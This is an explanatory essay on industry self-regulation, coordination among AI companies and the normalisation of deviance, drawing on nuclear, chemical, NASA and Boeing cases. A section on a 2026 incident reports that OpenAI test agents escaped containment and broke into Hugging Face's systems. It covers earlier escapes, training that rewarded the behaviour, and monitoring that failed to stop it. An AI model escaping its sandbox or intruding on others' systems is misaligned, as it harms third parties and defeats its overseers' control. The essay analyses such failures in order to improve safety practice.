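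At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure helped remove the people responsible for safety problems, but only after the regulator had acted. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, and the company, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant, which INPO had no power to do. INPO then told the company's leaders that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the chairman and president both left early the next year.

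After INPO was founded, emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one per reactor a year by the mid-1990s. Tighter regulation and operators' growing experience also contributed to the decline. INPO's inspections failed to prevent the severe corrosion that workers found in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, Ohio, in 2002.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a looser approach. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1988 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept its principles and work towards codes of practice on matters such as pollution, process safety and transport. In the early years they assessed their own progress with no required outside checks, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

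In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared companies in the programme with others in the industry, using public records of toxic releases from American chemical plants and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of penalties, which allowed a company to benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expense to others.

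Later evidence is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies in 2013 covering 1988 to 2001. In one, plants whose owners had joined released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. In the other, joining reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 70%. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions harm people who may never find out. If so, an AI scheme without penalties might help prevent highly visible incidents, such as agents breaking into other companies' servers, but do nothing to stop companies relabelling test failures.

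| | INPO | Responsible Care in its early years |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Visiting teams that included rivals' staff | Each company |
| Who saw the results | Chief executives and the insurer, but not the public | Mainly the company and the association |
| Cost of doing badly | Higher premiums, embarrassment among peers, pressure to replace managers | Very little |
| Cost of another member's accident | A bill for every operator, and perhaps the end of the industry | Damage to the industry's reputation |

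The sanctions gave a poorly run utility a reason to improve before it had an accident. Shared liability and fear for the whole industry gave the other utilities a reason to impose those sanctions, which is unpleasant and easy to avoid. INPO had the sanctions, these reasons to impose them, and a regulator that could close a plant, so nobody can say how well any one of them would have worked alone. The chemical association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, which suggests it came to see self-assessment as a weakness.

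AI companies would find it harder to copy INPO than Responsible Care. Most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a company in Pennsylvania lost no customers by explaining a safer procedure to one in Ohio. AI companies compete for the same users and researchers, and an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn a great deal unrelated to safety. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw a similar obstacle in 2011 when it recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. Professional evaluators bound to secrecy would be better inspectors for AI companies than rivals' engineers.

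A shared-liability agreement would be easier to apply to AI. Suppose five AI companies agreed to split equally the first $10 billion of damage from any member's model. Each could owe up to $2 billion for a rival's mistake, so each would have a reason to question a rival that was about to launch a model with unexplained test failures. The group's insurer could ask for the raw test logs and charge more if it didn't get them. But a company confident in its own work would resent paying for the others and might stay out, so a government would probably have to require membership before a company could release a frontier model.

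### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, AI developers made their most prominent attempt so far to show that they were willing to be careful if others were. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. Its central point about rivals resembles the two-company example: each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

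The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause. They wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party able to confirm that everyone was slowing down.

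Senior people at companies that normally compete fiercely signed the statement, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety and alignment. Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed it too. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, and that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government did. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

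The number of signatories varies between reports because people kept adding their names. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the count on launch day, 28 July, and a later version of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,386. A copy of the launch-day list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Almost a quarter of the launch-day signatories stayed anonymous, although the statement was mild and several of their bosses had signed it. Some may value privacy, but this suggests that speaking about safety still felt risky.

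OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement", and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. OpenAI left the timing open, saying that the world might need to pace development "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

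Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with the statement, although his chief scientist had signed it. In a *Wall Street Journal* article summarised by Semafor, he argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and expressed surprise at how much of the discussion was "filled with doom". His objection deserves an answer, because a system for pacing AI would need somebody to decide who may build what, and that power could outlast the emergency that justified it. Ilya Sutskever, who signed the statement, also warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

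The signatures are weak evidence of commitment, because most people gave up little by signing and the statement binds nobody. They are more useful for what the signatories learned about one another. An engineer at Google who privately favoured caution now knows that hundreds of people at rival companies do too. In the example, that knowledge could raise a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful from 30% to above the necessary 40%. However, the people who signed don't necessarily decide when their companies launch.

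### Do the leaders want rules that favour them?

Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. First, Anthropic would voluntarily let in embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

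The second step would need the government's help, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360 reported the same charge in its headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

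They have some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suits whichever company is ahead. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of its voluntary federal framework for frontier models. The government then kept the framework private. Critics told Nolan (2026) that the government might be quietly choosing who gets a head start.

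But the charge doesn't explain everything. Musk agreed with Amodei even though his company was not in the lead, and many signatories hold shares that would probably lose value in a serious slowdown. An honest company would also ask for the same thing as a cynical one, since neither can slow down alone without falling behind. Motives are therefore a poor test of a proposed rule. It is more useful to check whether the rule applies only to models above a certain level of capability, whether newcomers can meet it at a reasonable cost, who besides the leaders wrote it, and when it expires.

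The legal risk also depends on how binding the scheme is. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone has found and fixed the problem. According to Lawfare, companies run little risk if each decides independently to do this, because a violation of the main American law on the subject requires an agreement. A more binding scheme carries more risk, but the race models suggest that it would also work better.

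Uncertainty about the law already discourages much simpler cooperation. According to Just Security, company lawyers can't be confident enough to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. Companies could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One contributor pointed to a 1978 case as an obstacle. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason to suppress competition.

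That approach is sensible for sharing test methods and warnings about failures. It may not be enough for an agreement to slow down, which is the kind of restraint the engineers lost their case over. Congress or a regulator could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company, so the companies would not need an agreement.

### What has followed

Six days after Amodei published his plan on 12 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal deal to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint cites the July statement as an early sign of coordination. Whatever the courts decide, staff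 who sign the next statement will know that a lawyer may quote it.

President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI apocalypse on 21 September, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). Eight days later, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

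The accord improves on the 2023 White House pledges by calling for outside auditors and saying whom they should report to. It also includes Meta, which had stayed out of the July endorsements. But it is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. It resembles early Responsible Care with auditors added, and it does not address pace, which was the point of the employees' request. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

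The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would establish federal oversight of frontier AI. Its text predates the employees' statement by six days, so the statement can't have prompted it. The most concrete progress has been on Amodei's first step, embedding evaluators, which the companies could do without anyone's permission.

### Public pressure

Customers, investors, journalists and courts can make up for some of what the accord lacks by penalizing any company that rushes. The public seems to support them. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents in one poll supported a bill to slow AI down, although this report is second-hand and gives little indication of how strongly people felt.

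Pressure has changed what some developers do. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that regularly saved screenshots of a user's activity. Security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the stored data, and the press reported their findings. Within weeks Microsoft had promised stronger encryption, switched the feature off by default and postponed its release. These changes clearly followed the criticism, and Microsoft did delay the release, so this is fairly good evidence that the criticism worked.

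Lawsuits changed the conduct of Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. More families sued, and regulators began asking questions. A year later the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a larger sacrifice than adding a warning label, because it withdrew part of the core product from a group of keen users.

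The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained safety conditions from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. OpenAI needed them not to oppose the restructuring because a charity controlled the company. Under one condition, a committee of the nonprofit's board kept the power to halt a release. Outsiders have not yet seen the committee use that power against management's wishes, so it is unclear how much the concession will matter.

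Gains can also disappear once attention fades. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and the dispute received wide press coverage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025, so the protest changed its conduct for years but apparently didn't change its priorities.

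Investors are the least reliable source of pressure for safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid, investors pushed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. This implies he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who will also want a return.

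Selling shares forces companies to be franker. Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. But the same document set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A warning that protects a company from lawsuits doesn't oblige it to reduce the risk.

Pressure on the chemical industry improved its publicity but not its conduct. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one chemical company used to hurt the share prices of others, and that the industry's Responsible Care programme reduced this damage. Yet King and Lenox had found that members were reducing pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme had apparently reassured investors without making its members cut pollution any faster.

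AI companies and their allies have made similar attempts to improve the technology's image. Meta answered public hostility in July with a nostalgic video, which Fortune (2026) called the latest effort by a technology giant to reframe its story about AI. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though a new name does not change how a model behaves in testing. Novaknown quotes Axios describing an effort by Trump and the chief executives to "shed AI's toxic branding".

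In the cases where pressure worked, people demanded something specific that outsiders could check, such as a default setting or an age limit. It is much harder to campaign about how a company trains models that the public never sees. Even when a company changed course after criticism, it might have done so for reasons it didn't disclose, and nobody can observe what it would have done otherwise.

Large customers could apply the same principle to safety test results. A hospital group or government department could require every bidder to disclose how many trials its model failed, let an evaluator check that number against the raw logs, and accept a financial penalty if they differ. A company that reported six failures would then have less reason to fear losing the contract to a rival that also had six but relabelled three.

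## Keeping commitment from eroding

Suppose the team with six unexplained failures launches on schedule and nothing bad happens. Four months later, the next model fails seven of its 200 trials. The team agrees that six was fine last time and seven is hardly worse. They care about safety as much as before, but a year earlier any of them would have wanted to investigate. Each launch that goes well makes the next exception easier to accept, so a company can become less careful without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with seals that its engineers had seen fail.

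### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of several segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design assumed that the gas would never reach the rings. Vaughan and the presidential commission on the accident traced what happened when it did:

1. Engineers saw damage. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, they found that gas had burned into one of the rings. The joint had held.
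2. They judged the damage acceptable. More rings came back burned in early 1984. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that gas could burn away at most about 0.09 inches of a ring, and a test ring with slightly more than that missing still made a seal. NASA approved the next flight knowing that more rings might burn.
3. The shuttle kept flying. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot between two rings, so gas had got past the first. In April another first ring failed to seal at all, and gas burned its backup. That July NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar for six flights in a row.
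4. The flights became a precedent. On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching the next morning, because the forecast was below freezing and the rings had never flown colder than 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. NASA was supposed to establish that a flight was safe, but by 1986 the people urging caution had to prove that it was dangerous.

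Thiokol's engineers couldn't prove that night that cold was damaging the O-rings, partly because they compared only the flights that had come back with damage. One of those had launched at 75°F, so cold did not stand out as the cause. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches below 65°F but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 0.3%.

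The shuttle's record was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. Twenty-four flights without a loss are compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight, at the usual 95% confidence level. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, found that NASA managers put the risk at around 1 in 100,000. NASA would have needed about 300,000 launches without a loss to show from experience alone that the risk was that low.

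Vaughan concluded that the managers followed NASA's procedures and believed the launch was safe. This account fits the earlier years better than the final night, when several engineers objected openly and their managers overruled them. Whether managers recognize the danger still matters for prevention, because a large fine may deter one who weighs lives against the schedule but does little to influence one who sincerely thinks there is no danger.

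### Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

No one warned the operators at Three Mile Island about a mistake that operators at another plant had already made. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. The following February, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, and asked them to send operators new instructions. The instructions had not gone out by March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

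This could happen without anyone at the manufacturer hiding anything. Barkett and colleagues use Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" for the way divided work and long reporting lines keep information from people who could act on it. They add that operators at the plant had grown used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them, so the official procedures no longer described how people ran the reactor.

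The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how an overseer can lose its independence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change as acceptable. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about certification.

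After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the number of deaths to 346. After decades of working successfully with Boeing, the FAA had come to trust the company instead of checking its work.

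### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues (September 2026) identify four mechanisms behind these disasters. They argue that all four now operate at AI companies, which are much younger than NASA or Boeing were and build systems that are harder to inspect. The last column lists internal records that could test each claim.

| Mechanism | What it would look like at an AI company | Record that would test it |
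|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition makes safety tests look like delays | Launch minutes showing who had to prove their case |
| False assurance from past success | Each uneventful release lowers the evidence needed for the next | Days spent on unexplained results, launch by launch |
| Structural secrecy | Safety findings don't reach the people who decide | The date of each finding, and the date the decision-maker first saw it |
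| Loss of independent oversight | Companies write, run and enforce their own tests | Outside reviewers' objections and what the company did about them |

Their direct evidence is thin. They claim that people who urge caution at AI companies now carry the burden of proof, but they support this with general works on competition, such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, and cite no record of an actual launch decision. They concede that they have no conclusive evidence. They also acknowledge that AI companies employ large safety teams and know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, although they doubt that awareness is enough.

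The choice of cases is another weakness. The three disasters were chosen because investigators had documented them well, so they can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Suppose 400 of 1,000 risky projects drift and four of those end in disaster, compared with one of the 600 that don't drift. Investigators would find drift behind four of the five disasters, even though 99% of the drifting projects avoided disaster. Drift would have made disaster six times as likely, but nobody could work that out without also studying the projects that went well.

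Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test that outsiders could run. Changes to companies' safety policies should follow new information about risks if the companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and loosen the rules if they are drifting. The public record contains examples of both. Because of its rivals, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, while OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its own models misbehaved.

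Timing alone would prove little in such a crowded field. If rivals released major models at random, about once every three weeks, nearly half of all policy changes would fall within two weeks after a release just by chance. Researchers should therefore have people who don't know the dates judge whether each change loosened or tightened the policy, and only then compare those judgments with the timing of events.

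Barkett and colleagues also propose collecting the accounts of researchers who have left. Those researchers are more likely than the ones who stayed to think standards have slipped, so the study would need to interview both. Internal records would be more convincing than either group's accounts. A company could do much to refute the charge by showing that it still spends as long on an odd result as it did two years ago, and that ambiguous results have sometimes delayed a launch.

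The word "deviance" is also hard to apply to AI. NASA had a design rule that gas must not touch the O-rings. A company that has never written down an acceptable failure rate can't depart from one, and there would be no record of its drift.

### What OpenAI learned from a serious warning

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company had received several warnings:

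| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees told executives that the company was not monitoring models properly during tests | Executives said the tests had to move fast so that models could come out on time |
| Late May | An internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't | Leaders handling a later incident did not grasp what was going on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
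| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after agents caused an outage | Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and tests resumed |

The employees' emails come from a *New York Times* report, which Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces in part. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) describes the June alert, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the May and July events.

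This looks a lot like the years before Challenger. The executives' reply is an example of production pressure, and the May observation is a warning that failed to reach the people who needed it. Models had also escaped from test environments before, and an OpenAI employee told *TIME* that "we always try to patch them", according to The Decoder. Patching each escape and carrying on resembles what NASA did with its seals.

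But some of the evidence also fits simple ignorance. People have to see a danger and get used to it before they can normalise it, and OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents had been doing. Outsiders also don't know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If the on-call staff had dealt with fifty false alarms that month, their decision on 27 June looks more reasonable than it does in a table of warnings. If the report is accurate, the executives' reply is harder to excuse, because the employees had explained the problem to them.

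OpenAI disclosed its role quickly. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 20 July OpenAI found that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had brought in the FBI by then, so the connection might have come out anyway.

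The 37-page technical report that followed in August included some unflattering findings. According to Sabin, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for the kind of behaviour that led to the incident. Forlini noted that the report left out the exact instructions the models had received. The report said that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, while OpenAI's accompanying blog post more frankly said they "should have".

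The outside investigation had narrow terms. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that wasn't public. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. The investigation covered what the agents did but excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents during training, so the report can't explain why staff missed the warnings in May.

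Unlike an air accident investigator, METR depends on good relations with the companies it investigates, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It disclosed that these concerns influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams made a similar point. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent, and no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. Some officials can already demand answers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and IAPP reported that a Senate subcommittee planned an investigation and had asked OpenAI 16 questions. But a state prosecutor's office is unlikely to employ many people who can work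 out why a model misbehaved.

OpenAI's most useful change is that, after the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to continue the test rather than a reason to stop it. Staff could easily avoid the rule by giving an alert a lower severity grade. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

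The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But during the investigation it improved its monitors' ability to detect exactly this kind of behaviour, so this result may overstate how well they work. September's containment failure was a fairer test. Staff responded to the alert within minutes but took hours to stop the run.

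The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes how the company moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build its systems. Warnings may now reach developers more directly, whereas people can file concerns with a central team and then forget them. But the people assessing the risks may lose some independence, as with OpenAI's move of safety staff into its research division.

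After the Challenger accident, NASA reorganised its safety work and redesigned the booster joints that had failed. Flights resumed in September 1988, and NASA did not lose another shuttle for more than 14 years. During those years, foam often broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem, just as they had accepted damage to the joints' O-rings before Challenger. In 2003 foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and seven more astronauts died. The investigation board found that engineers worried about the wing had been required to prove that it was unsafe, as engineers had been before Challenger's launch.

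### A maintenance routine

A company therefore needs habits that keep working after people stop thinking about the last incident. Six habits would address the mechanisms Barkett and colleagues describe.

Written limits weaken production pressure if a company sets them before the results arrive. Before anybody runs the trials, when nobody knows whose schedule the rule will hurt, the safety officer should sign a rule that three failures in 200 trials will stop a launch. Large technology companies already do something like this for outages, in a discipline called site reliability engineering. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up those minutes, the company delays new features. Managers can usually override the limit, but Kroll and colleagues explain that the discipline deliberately makes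 this difficult and requires a review afterwards. They also point out that reliability serves the company's own long-term interests. A limit that mainly protects people outside the company will have less support inside it.

Some exceptions are reasonable, but each should be logged with an owner, a reason and an expiry date. An exception might last for one launch or 90 days, whichever ends first, and nobody should be able to renew it on the grounds that nothing has gone wrong so far, since that may be luck. A third request should go to the board's safety committee. Under that rule, the third of NASA's six waivers would have gone to such a committee. The log fails if renewal becomes a formality, so the auditors should report how many exceptions have expired and how many have continued.

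Near-miss reviews help with structural secrecy. Once a month, somebody with access to every team's incidents should read them together and look for connections. At OpenAI, such a reader might have compared the May observation with the June alert. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. According to The Decoder, it has called for companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases or at least review the findings. American aviation has a system that takes reports in confidence and largely without penalty, and Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar one for AI. A reviewer who receives 2,000 trivial reports may miss the important one, so teams should mark the few that surprised them.

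False assurance also carries over from one system to the next, which is a reason to require a new safety argument for each. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing told regulators the 737 MAX's new software had performed well in a military tanker, but the version in the MAX differed in important ways. An AI company shouldn't be able to argue that a new model is safe because the last one was. The team should list each assumption, say what evidence from the new model supports it, and ask somebody outside the team to try to break it. In a staged release, the team should also need evidence of safety, not just an absence of complaints, before moving to a larger group of users.

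Independent reviewers counter the slow loss of oversight, but appointing a critic isn't enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the dissent wasn't sincere. Reviewers need access to the raw results and the power to delay a launch, and their pay should not depend on the launch date. Even good reviewers can become too comfortable with the people they review. A company could replace a third of its reviewers every year, though it would lose some who know its systems well.

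Induction matters most when a company is growing fast, because new staff take whatever they find as the standard. If a company doubles in size every year while a tenth of its existing staff leave, then after two years only about a fifth of the staff will remember why a rule exists. This is structural secrecy over time, since the people who have to apply the rule never learn the reason for it. In their first week, new engineers should read the file of a real near miss and discuss what they would have done with someone who was there, which will teach them more than a slide about safety being everyone's responsibility.

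### Submarines and aircraft carriers

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, combines several of these habits and has run for more than 60 years. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. It covers only the systems that keep water out and help a flooding submarine surface. Shipyards must keep recorded evidence that each part meets its specification, and can't rely on an experienced welder's word instead. Separate authorities are responsible for the submarine programme, the engineering standards and the safety checks, and the manager responsible for the schedule can't waive a requirement alone. Staff also take yearly training that reviews the loss of the Thresher.

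Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968. Kroll and colleagues describe the Scorpion as covered by the programme, but the Navy told Congress in 2003 that it had never certified the vessel. Kroll and colleagues also say the Navy had cut safety work from the Scorpion's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. No certified submarine has been lost, although nobody has established why the Scorpion sank.

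Better designs and a smaller fleet must account for some of the improvement. An AI company would struggle to copy the programme's insistence on recorded evidence, because inspectors can't yet measure whether a model will behave well in a new situation the way they can measure a weld. The programme's narrow scope would be easier to copy. A company that applies its strictest rules to a few disastrous outcomes is more likely to keep them up for decades than one that applies them to everything.

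Since the 1980s, researchers have studied "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations with surprisingly few accidents. In one well-known story, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted aircraft to bases on land until they found the tool, and the sailor received a public commendation the next day. According to Kroll and colleagues, such organisations attend to small irregularities, value maintenance as well as novelty, and make clear who is accountable for a decision.

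This research has the opposite bias to disaster inquiries. The organisations were chosen for their good records, so we can't tell how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. A navy in peacetime can also divert aircraft for a lost tool more easily than a company can miss a launch date. The story still illustrates enacted priority well, because every sailor on the ship saw what the captain would give up for a single honest report.

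### What managers can still change

Kroll and colleagues' warning that managers can't install a culture applies to any such routine. They argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. It affects which actions staff see as possible and legitimate, but somebody still has to take those actions. They also warn that safety documents can become expensive rituals. A company might keep a meticulous log of exceptions that nobody with authority reads, and be worse off than before because everyone feels reassured by it.

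The objection is right about culture, and it counts against any company that treats a training course as sufficient. It is weaker against the parts of the routine that change who makes decisions. Managers can't order engineers to believe that safety comes first, but they can decide who may stop a launch, when an exception expires and whether the person who delayed the last release gets promoted. Kroll and colleagues accept this when they credit site reliability engineering with getting leaders to commit in advance to delays they would otherwise resist. They also cite evidence that some team training improves safety when it helps junior staff overcome hierarchy.

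To check whether its safety routine has become a formality, a company could have its auditors list, every six months, the launches that a written limit delayed, the exceptions that expired and the plans that a reviewer changed. If the list is empty, either unusually few problems arose or the company has stopped taking its rules seriously, and the auditors should read the files to find out which.

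This check depends on leaders wanting to know the answer. Kroll and colleagues argue that when safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, the pressure to keep commitments has to come from outside, for example through regulation. Challenger's engineers had a written constraint against launching, but it failed because the people who could waive it also had a schedule to meet.
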